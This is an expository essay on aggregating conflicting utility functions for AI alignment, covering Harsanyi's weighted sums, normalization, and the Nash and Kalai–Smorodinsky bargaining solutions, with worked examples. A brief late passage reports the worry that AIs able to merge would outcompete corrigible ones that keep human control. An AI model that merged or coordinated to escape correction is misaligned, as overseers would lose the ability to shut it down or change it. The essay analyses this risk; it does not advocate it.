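# Shapley values and bargaining solutions for combining conflicting utility functions in AI alignment

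## Whose utility functions need combining, and the terms of bargaining theory

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. In the simplest case, a system serves one person or a group who largely agree. Many systems serve people who disagree, so somebody has to choose a rule for turning conflicting preferences into one decision. Economists and mathematicians have studied such rules since the middle of the twentieth century in cooperative game theory, the part of game theory in which the parties can make binding agreements. Bargaining theory is the branch that studies which agreement they should reach. The field's best-known results are the Nash bargaining solution and the Shapley value. Writers on alignment have borrowed both as alternatives to the simpler method of adding everyone's utilities together.

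Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a robot that will divide a cake for Alice and Bob. It can give the whole cake to Alice, the whole cake to Bob, or half to each. Both value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. No choice is best for both, since Alice's favourite option is Bob's worst. Halving the cake is still an easy answer, because their positions are symmetric and a coin toss for the whole cake would be worth only 15 to each. Most disagreements are not symmetric, which makes it much less obvious what the robot should do.

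### Who the parties are

Here, a party is anyone or anything whose utility function is being combined with others. Alignment writers have used the word for people, for moral theories or goals within one mind, and for AI systems that might merge. An argument that works for one kind of party can fail for another.

The familiar case is combining the utility functions of people, and it already arises when developers train language models on human feedback. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators really disagree, fitting the score merges their conflicting judgments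 into one collective preference, while the standard method treats the conflict as noise around a shared truth. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that the technique began with single-human settings, although developers now almost always apply it to data from many annotators. They also doubt that the annotators' choices express anyone's utility. An annotator who says which answer is less harmful is applying a standard, and she may want something different for herself. If they are right, much of the disagreement in this data is about standards, and a rule for trading off people's interests may be the wrong tool for resolving it.

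Other writers start from people who commission a system together. Critch and Russell consider individuals, companies or states that build or buy one agent to act for all of them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) model one agent that assists any number of humans with widely different preferences. In the version they analyse, the robot tries to maximize the sum of the humans' payoffs. The AI intermediary is the closest case to bargaining in the everyday sense. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) gives the examples of supply-chain contracts, wireless spectrum allocation and legal disputes, where the agent proposes a division and the stakeholders accept or reject it. An annotator, by contrast, cannot reject the finished chatbot and return everyone to where they started, so she is a party in a weaker sense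 than a firm negotiating a contract.

The same problem can arise for a single person. Someone unsure whether eating meat is permissible gives some credence to several moral theories that rank her options differently. An AI system unsure which moral theory to follow would be in the same position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, take up a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, who compared the theories to delegates in a parliament. In the 2019 draft of their paper, each theory is a player with its own utility function, and the decision-maker's credence in a theory sets its bargaining weight. They grant that the bargaining is only a metaphor. Theories do not negotiate, and there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

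The essay *Coalitional agency* applies a similar picture to sub-agents, which are parts of one mind or system modelled as having their own utility functions. On this account, the goals inside an agent tend to preserve themselves, and they bargain with a higher-level goal of making the whole collection more systematic. A crude sub-agent that secured its influence early might keep much of it even as the others grow far more intelligent. There is therefore no reason to expect a sub-agent's weight, which comes from its history, to match the weight a moral theory gets from credence.

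AI systems might also bargain with each other. *Value handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes a thought experiment from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, in which a human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien-made one that wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources, and even the winner might end up too weak to face a rival. The two could split the universe instead. If they trusted each other, a more attractive option would be to merge into one superintelligence that held both sets of values in proportion to the parents' strength or their chances of winning the war. This is speculative, and it assumes that each system has something like a utility function that a successor could inherit, which is far from clear for neural networks. The scenario does at least make clear that the alternative to a deal is war.

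The output a rule must produce depends on the case. A chatbot's users all share the same model, so the rule must pick a policy, which fixes how the system acts in each situation. In other cases the rule must divide something. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a philanthropist who splits her donations among charities in proportion to her credence in the theories that recommend them. A supply contract needs both, since the firms must decide what to make and who pays whom. Merging AIs need a policy for their successor, and they can reach it by agreeing on how much weight each parent's values will carry. Among the rules, the Nash bargaining solution selects an outcome, the Shapley value divides a total, and the coco (cooperative-competitive) value does both.

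### Utility functions, with an example

A utility function uses numbers to represent a party's preferences over outcomes and over lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. The modern version comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, uses the example of a Mr Smith, who may expect a Buick tomorrow, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose Smith can rank any two such prospects, and if he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C. Suppose also that replacing one prospect in a lottery with another he likes equally well makes no difference to him, and that for any three prospects, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to him as the middle one. Then his preferences can be represented by numbers such that the utility of a lottery is the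 average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that some moral theories violate these assumptions, such as those that judge a gamble by its worst possible result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often violate them too, and that rational agents need not obey them.

Suppose a system serves two goals, A and B, and must follow one of three policies. Policy P is worth 10 to A and 0 to B, written (10, 0). Policy Q is worth (7, 5), and policy R is worth (0, 6). The goals could belong to two people, two moral theories or two AI systems about to merge; the arithmetic is the same. The numbers represent preferences between gambles. A's 7 for Q means that Q is as good for A as a lottery with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of R, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. B's 5 means that Q is as good for B as a lottery with a 5/6 chance of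 R and a 1/6 chance of P.

If the parties cannot agree, they get (0, 0). This is the fallback point, also called the disagreement point or threat point. Nash likewise sets each party's utility to zero when they do not cooperate. Where the fallback point comes from is contested, but here it is taken as given.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that A and B can reach together, including through lotteries. To carry out a lottery over policies, a system can draw one policy at random at the start and follow it from then on, as Critch and Russell describe. A draw with equal odds between P and Q gives expected utilities of (8.5, 2.5), the point halfway between them. On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, lotteries fill in the straight lines between the available points and the space those lines enclose, forming a four-sided figure with corners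 at the fallback, P, Q and R. This figure is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and Nash's solution requires this property. A lottery can be fair or unfair only in prospect, because one party may be left with nothing after the draw.

The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible outcomes at which neither party can gain without the other losing. Here it has two straight segments. From R at (0, 6) to Q at (7, 5), A gains seven units and B loses one. From Q to P at (10, 0), B loses one and two thirds units for each unit A gains. A coin toss between P and R gives expected utilities of (5, 3), which is well inside the frontier, since both parties would prefer Q.

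That rules out many bad options, but choosing among the rest requires a further principle. R, Q, P and every mixture of two neighbouring points along the line are on the frontier, even though P gives B nothing beyond the fallback.

### Why the units are arbitrary

Adding up looks like the natural principle. Q has the largest total, 12 against 10 for P and 6 for R. But Nash notes that if a function *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The zero and the unit are conventions, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiply all of A's numbers by 10:

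| Policy | A | B | Sum | A × 10 | B | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Q | 7 | 5 | 12 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| R | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A's preferences have not changed. A still ranks P above Q and Q above R, and still finds Q exactly as good as a 70% chance of P with a 30% chance of R, since 70 is 70% of 100. But P now has the largest sum instead of Q, so B gets nothing instead of 5 out of a possible 6.

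A factor smaller than 10 can also change which option has the largest sum. Q has the largest sum when the multiplier on A's numbers is between one seventh and five thirds, P wins above that range, and R wins below it. These two limits are the slopes of the two segments of the frontier, so choosing a unit for A amounts to choosing a point on the frontier. Shifting A's zero has no such effect, because adding 100 to each of A's numbers adds 100 to every total and leaves their order unchanged. Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore explain how A's unit compares with B's, and the preferences of A and B, taken separately, don't determine this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make no such comparison between moral theories in their model, and they don't assume a privileged zero for any theory.

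Dropping the numbers and keeping only each party's order of preference, as a way to avoid the problem, loses too much information. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the usual reward-learning method ranks responses by their Borda scores, where a response's score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival. Suppose A and B are two annotators and P, Q and R are three responses, each equally likely to come up as the rival. A's order is the exact reverse of B's, so every comparison splits evenly and all three responses score one half. Q is nearly as good as the favourite for B and fairly good for A, but the comparisons don't capture this. Information about the annotators' preferences between lotteries would distinguish Q from P and R.

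### Payments and coalitions

Sometimes the parties do have a common measure. Utility is transferable if they can pay one another in some resource, usually money, and everyone's utility is linear in it, so that an extra dollar is worth as much to a party that already has many as to one that has few. Nash treats this as a reasonable approximation when the sums at stake are modest. If A and B could make such payments, and their numbers were already amounts of money, they would adopt Q for its total of 12 and divide the 12 as they liked. A could pay B 1, leaving both with 6. The bent frontier would become a straight line from (12, 0) to (0, 12). Multiplying only A's numbers by 10 would then misstate what A is willing to pay, so all the numbers would have to change together, as when dollars become cents. The example as it stands has no such resource, and the total of 12 depends on the units chosen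 for each party's numbers.

The last term, coalition, means any group of one or more parties acting together. With payments allowed, A and B can each secure 0 alone and 12 together. Two parties form three coalitions, three parties form seven, and ten parties form 1,023. To apply a rule based on coalitions, such as the Shapley value, you need to know what each coalition could achieve. For companies that might strike a separate deal, this is a factual question, though often a hard one. If the parties are three moral theories in one person's head, two of them cannot act without the third, so whoever applies the rule has to stipulate what the pair would be worth.

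## Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum of utilities

A weighted sum needs no information about coalitions. To apply it, a system multiplies each party's utility by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The rule's defenders argue that a system with consistent preferences must use it, even though the units of utility are arbitrary, because under any other rule the system would be prepared to make choices that every party thinks are worse.

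### The theorem

The argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each party's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function represents them. He assumed the same of the group's preferences, where "the group" means whoever chooses on the parties' behalf, such as a government or an AI system. He also assumed that if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function has the form

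*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the parties' utility functions, the *w*'s are fixed weights and *b* is a constant that affects no choice. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) point out that Harsanyi's first proof was faulty and supply another, so the theorem itself is safe.

So far, some weights could be zero or negative. To get positive weights, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a stronger premise called ex-ante Pareto, which adds that the group prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. "Ex ante" means that the parties judge the lottery before the draw.

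The policies P, Q and R from the earlier example show where the addition comes from. They are worth (10, 0), (7, 5) and (0, 6) to A and B, and the fallback is worth (0, 0). Let the group's utility for the fallback also be 0. Now compare two lotteries. One gives a 60% chance of Q and a 40% chance of the fallback. The other gives a 42% chance of P, a 50% chance of R and an 8% chance of the fallback. A expects 4.2 from either, and B expects 3 from either. Both are indifferent, so the group must be too:

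0.6 × *U*(Q) = 0.42 × *U*(P) + 0.5 × *U*(R).

Dividing by 0.6 gives *U*(Q) = 0.7 × *U*(P) + 5/6 × *U*(R), so the group's utilities for P and R determine its utility for Q. If we call *U*(P)/10 the weight on A and *U*(R)/6 the weight on B, the group's utility for Q is 7 times A's weight plus 5 times B's.

The general proof covers every lottery at once. Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the parties' expected utilities. The unanimity premise implies that two lotteries at the same point have the same value for the group, so the group's utility depends only on the point. The expected-utility axioms imply that the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the same mixture of their values. A function on a convex set that preserves mixtures is linear apart from a constant, and a linear function of the parties' utilities is a weighted sum.

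### What it costs to reject the conclusion

Suppose a designer wants a system to care about equality and treats A's and B's units as comparable. She sets the value of each outcome to the lower of the two parties' utilities, and the system maximizes expected value. P and R are then worth 0 to the system and Q is worth 5. A coin toss between P and R is worth 0 and a coin toss between Q and the fallback is worth 2.5, so the system chooses the second. Both parties would prefer the first toss, which gives A an expected utility of 5 instead of 3.5 and B 3 instead of 2.5.

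The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* turns this into advice for AI designers. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that adding a separate term for equality to such an AI's utility function risks making it choose something that humanity unanimously rejects. It also argues that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and that their own utility functions already reflect that risk aversion.

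The designer may still object to the toss between P and R because it is certain to leave one party with nothing, even if both parties were willing to gamble. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows how ex-ante Pareto excludes this concern. Ann and Bob each have a fruit they like and would hate to get a coconut. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each has a 50% chance of a coconut either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the two lotteries are equally good. Anyone who thinks it matters whether people share the same fate will disagree. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, some philosophers therefore accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

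Other critics, including Peter Diamond in his objection about coin flips, reject the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never reverses the preference between them. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that it does not extend well to parties with their own subjective probabilities.

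Harsanyi claimed to have put utilitarianism on a new footing. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but replied that the theorem had little to do with utilitarianism (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015). Utilitarians want to maximize total wellbeing. The functions in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries, and further argument is needed to show that they measure how well anyone's life is going. This matters less to an engineer who only wants a consistent rule for choosing policies, but without that argument she can't claim that the policy with the highest total produces the most wellbeing.

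### Why every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum

If the feasible set is convex, every point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This related result comes from geometry and requires no assumption about the group's preferences.

The proof starts with a frontier point *x* and the region of points that are better than *x* for every party. With two parties, this region is everything above and to the right of *x*. The feasible set contains no point in it, since otherwise *x* would not be on the frontier. Both sets are convex, and any two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a flat boundary: a line for two parties, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. This boundary passes through *x* because *x* is in the feasible set and the better region contains points as close to *x* as you like. Mathematicians call it a supporting hyperplane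 because it touches the feasible set without cutting into it.

A hyperplane is the set of points where some weighted sum of the utilities has a given value. We can choose the signs of the weights so that the sum is at least this value in the better region and at most this value in the feasible set. No weight can then be negative. If A's weight were negative, raising A's utility without limit would stay within the better region but eventually bring the sum below this value. So every weight is zero or positive, at least one is positive, and no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than *x*.

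In the example, Q is a corner of the frontier. Many lines touch the feasible set there, so a range of weights selects Q. The point (8.5, 2.5), halfway between P and Q, lies on a straight segment. Only the line along that segment touches the set there, so the weights must be in the ratio 5 to 3. With those weights, P scores 50, Q scores 35 + 15 = 50, and the halfway point scores 42.5 + 7.5 = 50. Maximizing this sum therefore doesn't favor the halfway point over P, even though P leaves B with nothing.

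Convexity is essential. Suppose a system could choose only P, R or a compromise worth (4, 3), and could not use lotteries. Neither P nor R is better than the compromise for both parties, but no weights select it. For the compromise to score at least as high as P, B's weight must be at least twice A's, and for it to score at least as high as R, B's weight must be at most four thirds of A's. Lotteries remove the problem, because a 45% chance of P and a 55% chance of R gives (4.5, 3.3), which both parties prefer to the compromise.

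By the geometric result, any rule that picks an efficient outcome can be described afterwards as maximizing a weighted sum, with weights worked out from that outcome. But the weights may change from one problem to the next. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the same weights must apply to every choice the group makes. This is a much stronger requirement, and it holds only if the group itself satisfies the expected-utility axioms.

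### Where the weights come from

Neither result determines the weights. Setting them is the problem of arbitrary units again because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe, one can always choose units for the parties' utilities that turn the group's weighted sum into an unweighted one.

The traditional utilitarian answer is to compare wellbeing directly. If a policy saves B from severe pain and costs A a mild inconvenience, most people would confidently say that B gains more than A loses. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. Many economists and philosophers have doubted that we know enough about other minds for such comparisons to mean anything. Harsanyi thought equal weights needed no extra moral postulate. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he argues that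 someone choosing impartially should imagine an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, which makes her expected utility the average of everyone's. But to compute that average, she must already have everyone's utilities on one scale. Comparing wellbeing also does not apply to moral theories or paperclip-making AIs, which may have no wellbeing to compare.

Normalization avoids the comparison by using each party's own numbers to set its scale. The simplest version assigns 0 to each party's worst option and 1 to its best. Dividing A's utilities by 10 makes P, Q and R worth 1, 0.7 and 0 to A, and dividing B's by 6 makes them worth 0, 0.83 and 1 to B. The sums are then about 1.53 for Q and 1 each for P and R. Multiplying all of A's original numbers by 10 no longer changes the result.

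Unfortunately, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a policy T that is worth 0 to A and −20 to B. Nobody would choose T, because B thinks it is far worse than any other option and A likes it no better than R. But B's utilities now span 26 units instead of 6, so the five-unit gap between P and Q shrinks to 0.19 on B's scale. A's gap of 0.3 in the other direction is now larger, so the system switches from Q to P.

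Owen Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued for equalizing variance instead. Variance measures how widely a party's utilities for the options are spread around their average. Dividing each party's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives every party the same spread. Part of the appeal is that if a party exaggerates its likes and dislikes, its variance rises and the scaling shrinks its utilities. The table shows each party's original utilities divided by their standard deviation, with every listed policy counted as equally likely.

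| Scaling | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | Q |
| Equal variance | 2.39 | 3.58 | 2.29 | Q |
| 0 to 1, with T on the list | 1.77 | 1.66 | 1.00 | P |
| Equal variance, with T on the list | 2.28 | 2.07 | 0.57 | P |

The result still depends on T after equalizing variance, but the designer can limit that dependence by giving T a low probability. If T has a 1% probability and the other three options share the rest equally, the system goes back to Q. The designer then has to justify a probability for each option, which is hard when the options are policies that a system might or might not consider.

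Both methods also give every party a scale of the same size, though some parties may deserve more weight than others. Someone with a mild preference about the colour of a bus is treated the same as someone who needs the bus to reach a hospital. A designer who objects must go back to comparing wellbeing or find another reason to give one party more weight.

### Merging by weighted sum

Bargaining power is another possible source of weights, and the natural one for AI systems that might merge. In *trade or merge?*, an email to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared such systems to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they must pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but they have to keep managers and employees acting in the owners' interests. Two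 AIs could build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. They would need to check the new system only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Dai did not say how to set the weights. Scott Alexander's *Values handshakes* bases them on each AI's chance of winning a war. If one AI has a 60% chance and the other 40%, they build a successor that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. But weights of 60 and 40 need not produce that mix. Suppose each AI's utility is the number of its favourite objects, and every piece of matter would make equally many of either. Each piece then adds more to the weighted sum as paperclips, so the successor makes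 only paperclips. A 60–40 split does result if the utilities are the logarithms of the amounts produced, because each additional object then adds less utility than the one before. Maximising a weighted sum can therefore implement a bargain, but the two AIs must still agree on weights that produce the outcome they want.

When the frontier is straight, it may be impossible to choose weights that make a compromise strictly optimal. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagined one party that cares only whether 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and another that cares only whether 90% becomes staples. Each has a 30% chance of getting its way if they fight. Both would prefer a coin toss to fighting, but a single expected-utility maximizer can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Unequal weights give one party everything,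 and equal weights leave the successor indifferent. The parties could toss the coin first and then build a successor with the winner's goal. The commenter agreed that this technically works but found it unsatisfying, because the parties have already chosen the outcome and the successor does not embody their joint preferences.

A more basic doubt is whether AIs will have utility functions that anyone could add. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that without explicit utility functions, AIs are no better placed to merge than humans are, and that expecting them to read each other's source code is like expecting people to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Defenders of merging reply that an AI might not need to write down its utility function. It could isolate the part of its neural network that evaluates outcomes, and the merged successor could maximize a weighted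 average of the two original AIs' evaluations. They add that if this is too hard for some AIs, others whose goals are easier to separate may outcompete them by merging.

That reply assumes that such a part exists and that each side can verify it has found the right part. Developers already merge models by combining their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but this isn't the same as adding utilities, and the merged model won't necessarily pursue the original models' goals in any agreed proportion.

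If merging turns out to be feasible, some safety measures could make AIs less competitive. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, because humans would have to keep the same control over the successor. It might then be at a disadvantage against AIs that are free to merge.

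## The Nash bargaining solution and its rivals

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, whereas the Nash bargaining solution needs no weights in advance. For each feasible outcome, subtract each party's utility at the fallback point from what the outcome gives it, then multiply these gains together. The solution is the outcome with the largest product. For two parties, the rule is to maximize

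(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ) × (*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ),

where *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the utilities of A and B, *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are their fallback utilities, and neither party may end up below its fallback.

In the running example, policies P, Q and R are worth (10, 0), (7, 5) and (0, 6) to the two parties, and the fallback is (0, 0). The Nash solution selects Q, whose product of gains is 35. P and R each have a product of zero because one party gains nothing. Lotteries over the policies also have lower products than Q. An even lottery between P and Q, for example, has a product of 8.5 × 2.5, or about 21.

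### Nash's axioms and proof

Multiplying utilities looks like an odd thing to do. Nash arrived at it by asking what any reasonable solution should satisfy, and four conditions turn out to be enough:

- Pareto optimality. The parties never settle on an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
- Independence of utility units. Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function makes no difference to which outcome they choose.
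- Symmetry. If the problem looks the same after the two parties swap places, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would choose some outcome from a large feasible set, they would choose the same outcome from any smaller set that still contains it, provided the fallback is the same.

Nash built the second condition into his utility functions instead of listing it as an assumption. He took symmetry to mean that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining. The product rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

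The example shows how the proof works. Since units don't matter, we can divide A's utilities by 7 and B's by 5. Q is then worth (1, 1), P is worth (1.43, 0) and R is worth (0, 1.2). No feasible point has utilities adding up to more than 2. The same is true whenever we scale the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). If some feasible point did add up to more than 2, moving slightly from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, but 1 is the maximum.

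Next, imagine a larger feasible set, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It is symmetric, so the parties must gain equally, and the only efficient point where they do is (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside this triangle and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) must be the solution to the real problem too, and that is Q. (Nash drew a square instead of a triangle, to cover feasible sets with points below the fallback.)

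A separate argument for the Nash solution comes from modeling how bargaining might proceed. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and the sum shrinks each time one of them refuses. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that if each refusal leaves a fraction *δ* of the sum, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + *δ*) of it. That share is about 52.6% if each refusal shrinks the sum by 10%, and about 50.3% if it shrinks the sum by 1%. As the shrinkage approaches zero, the division approaches the Nash solution. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, cites results of this kind as one of two justifications for the rule, alongside the axioms. They are a good reason to expect patient negotiators to end up near the Nash solution, but a weaker reason to impose it on parties who never negotiate, such as a chatbot's annotators.

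### How the rule supplies the weights

Every efficient outcome of a convex problem, including the Nash solution, maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. For the Nash solution, the weights are the reciprocals of the parties' gains. Suppose A gains 7 and B gains 5 at the solution. A small change that adds *x* to A's utility and *y* to B's changes the product of their gains by a proportion of roughly *x*/7 + *y*/5. No feasible change can make this sum positive at the maximum, so the solution also maximizes A's utility divided by 7 plus B's utility divided by 5. With these weights, the total is 2 at Q, 1.43 at P and 1.2 at R.

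Nash gave an example that shows how the weights affect the solution. Bill and Jack can barter their possessions but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat, and gets Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 in utility and Jack gains 5. The table divides Bill's value for each item by 12 and Jack's by 5.

| Item | First owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Final owner |
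|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

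Each item goes to the person whose weighted value for it is higher. Bill's raw number for the ball is twice Jack's, but Jack gets it because he has gained less from the deal overall, so his utility carries more weight. Maximizing the sum of the raw numbers would allow a different trade, in which Bill hands over only the book for the pen, toy and knife. That raises the total to 18, compared with 17 under the Nash solution, but Jack gains nothing.

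So the rule supplies the weights that Harsanyi leaves open, but only for one problem at a time. The parties learn the weights only by solving the problem, and a new option can change them. Parties could get closer to Harsanyi's fixed weights by bargaining once, over complete policies, and keeping the resulting weights, but those weights would still not single out a solution on a straight stretch of the frontier.

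### The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

The Nash rule can leave B worse off even when B's options improve. Suppose engineers find a better version of P that is still worth 10 to A but is worth 4 to B instead of 0. For any given level of utility for A, B can now get at least as much as before, and often more. But the new policy's product of utilities is 40, higher than Q's 35, so the Nash rule selects it and B's utility falls from 5 to 4.

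Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity and kept his other three axioms. The resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution. Monotonicity requires that B not end up with less if A's best possible result stays the same and the most B can get at each level of A's utility does not fall.

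The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each party could gain without pushing the other below its fallback, which in the original example is 10 for A and 6 for B. It then selects the efficient outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain. On a graph, this is the point where a straight line from the fallback to (10, 6) crosses the frontier. A lottery with a 2/17 chance of P and a 15/17 chance of Q reaches this point, giving A about 7.35 and B about 4.41, or 73.5% of the maximum for each. With the better version of P, the solution moves to about (7.86, 4.71), so both parties benefit from the improvement.

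The egalitarian solution, which Kalai introduced later, equalizes the gains themselves. More generally, it makes the smallest gain as large as possible. It satisfies both monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not independence of utility units. In the example, a 75% chance of Q and a 25% chance of R gives each party 5.25.

| Rule | Lottery | Utility of A | Utility of B | Axiom it gives up | Needs comparable units? |
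|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Q for certain | 7 | 5 | Monotonicity | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12% P, 88% Q | 7.35 | 4.41 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No |
| Egalitarian | 75% Q, 25% R | 5.25 | 5.25 | Independence of utility units | Yes |

Multiplying all of A's utilities by 10 does not affect the lotteries in the first two rows, but it changes the egalitarian lottery to about an 8% chance of Q and a 92% chance of R. A's utility is then 5.9 on the new scale, or 0.59 on the old one. A loses nearly everything because the egalitarian rule equalizes gains, and A's gains now look ten times as large. If the system adds utilities instead, the same rescaling gives A everything. Both rules therefore need utilities in comparable units.

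### Should unused options matter?

Without comparable units, the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on whether one accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing P from the example leaves the Nash solution at Q, since the parties were not going to use P anyway. But it also lowers A's maximum gain from 10 to 7, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (6, 5.14) and gives A 1.35 units less than before.

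The pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor finds the axiom baffling because an option that heavily favours one party can serve as a bargaining chip. For example, A can offer to drop P if B drops R. Under the Nash rule, A could lose every option to the right of Q, and with them those bargaining chips, without any effect on the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a similar worry, which they trace to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 game theory textbook, that the best result a party could get may set its level of aspiration and so affect what it will settle for.

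Nash had defended the axiom by arguing that if two people agree a certain bargain is fair, they should be willing to promise not to pursue any bargain outside some smaller set that contains it, since the promise commits them to less than the bargain itself does. This argument works if they have already settled on Q, but it won't persuade A to give up P while the outcome is still open and P is useful as a bargaining chip.

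A better reply is that the axiom makes the result less sensitive to how someone describes the problem. Suppose A's engineers add a policy worth (13, 0), which B has no reason to accept. The Nash solution is still Q, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (8.37, 3.86), so A gains a full unit at B's expense just by listing an extreme demand. An AI system choosing among policies has no natural list of options, which makes this sensitivity a serious weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution would also move if the new policy were worth more than 14 to A, because a lottery between that policy and Q would then have a higher Nash product than Q alone.

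The axiom also goes further than common sense requires. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a philanthropist choosing between grant applications, one of which proposes to study migraines by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. Some other application is at least as good according to every theory he takes seriously, and far better according to at least one. The migraine proposal should therefore not affect how he chooses among the rest. A rule only has to ignore options that are off the Pareto frontier to meet this requirement, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does so as long as the fallback stays the same. Policy T, the option worth (0, −20) that switched the normalized sum from Q to P, has no effect on either bargaining rule. The dispute is over extreme options like P, which are on the frontier. Treating these as bargaining chips is reasonable when the parties have real alternatives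 that everyone can verify, but Nash's axiom is safer when a designer or one of the parties writes the list of options.

### Geometric rationality

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) argues for the Nash solution without relying on Nash's axioms. The post is the first in a series called Geometric Rationality, named for geometric averages, which are calculated by multiplying numbers instead of adding them.

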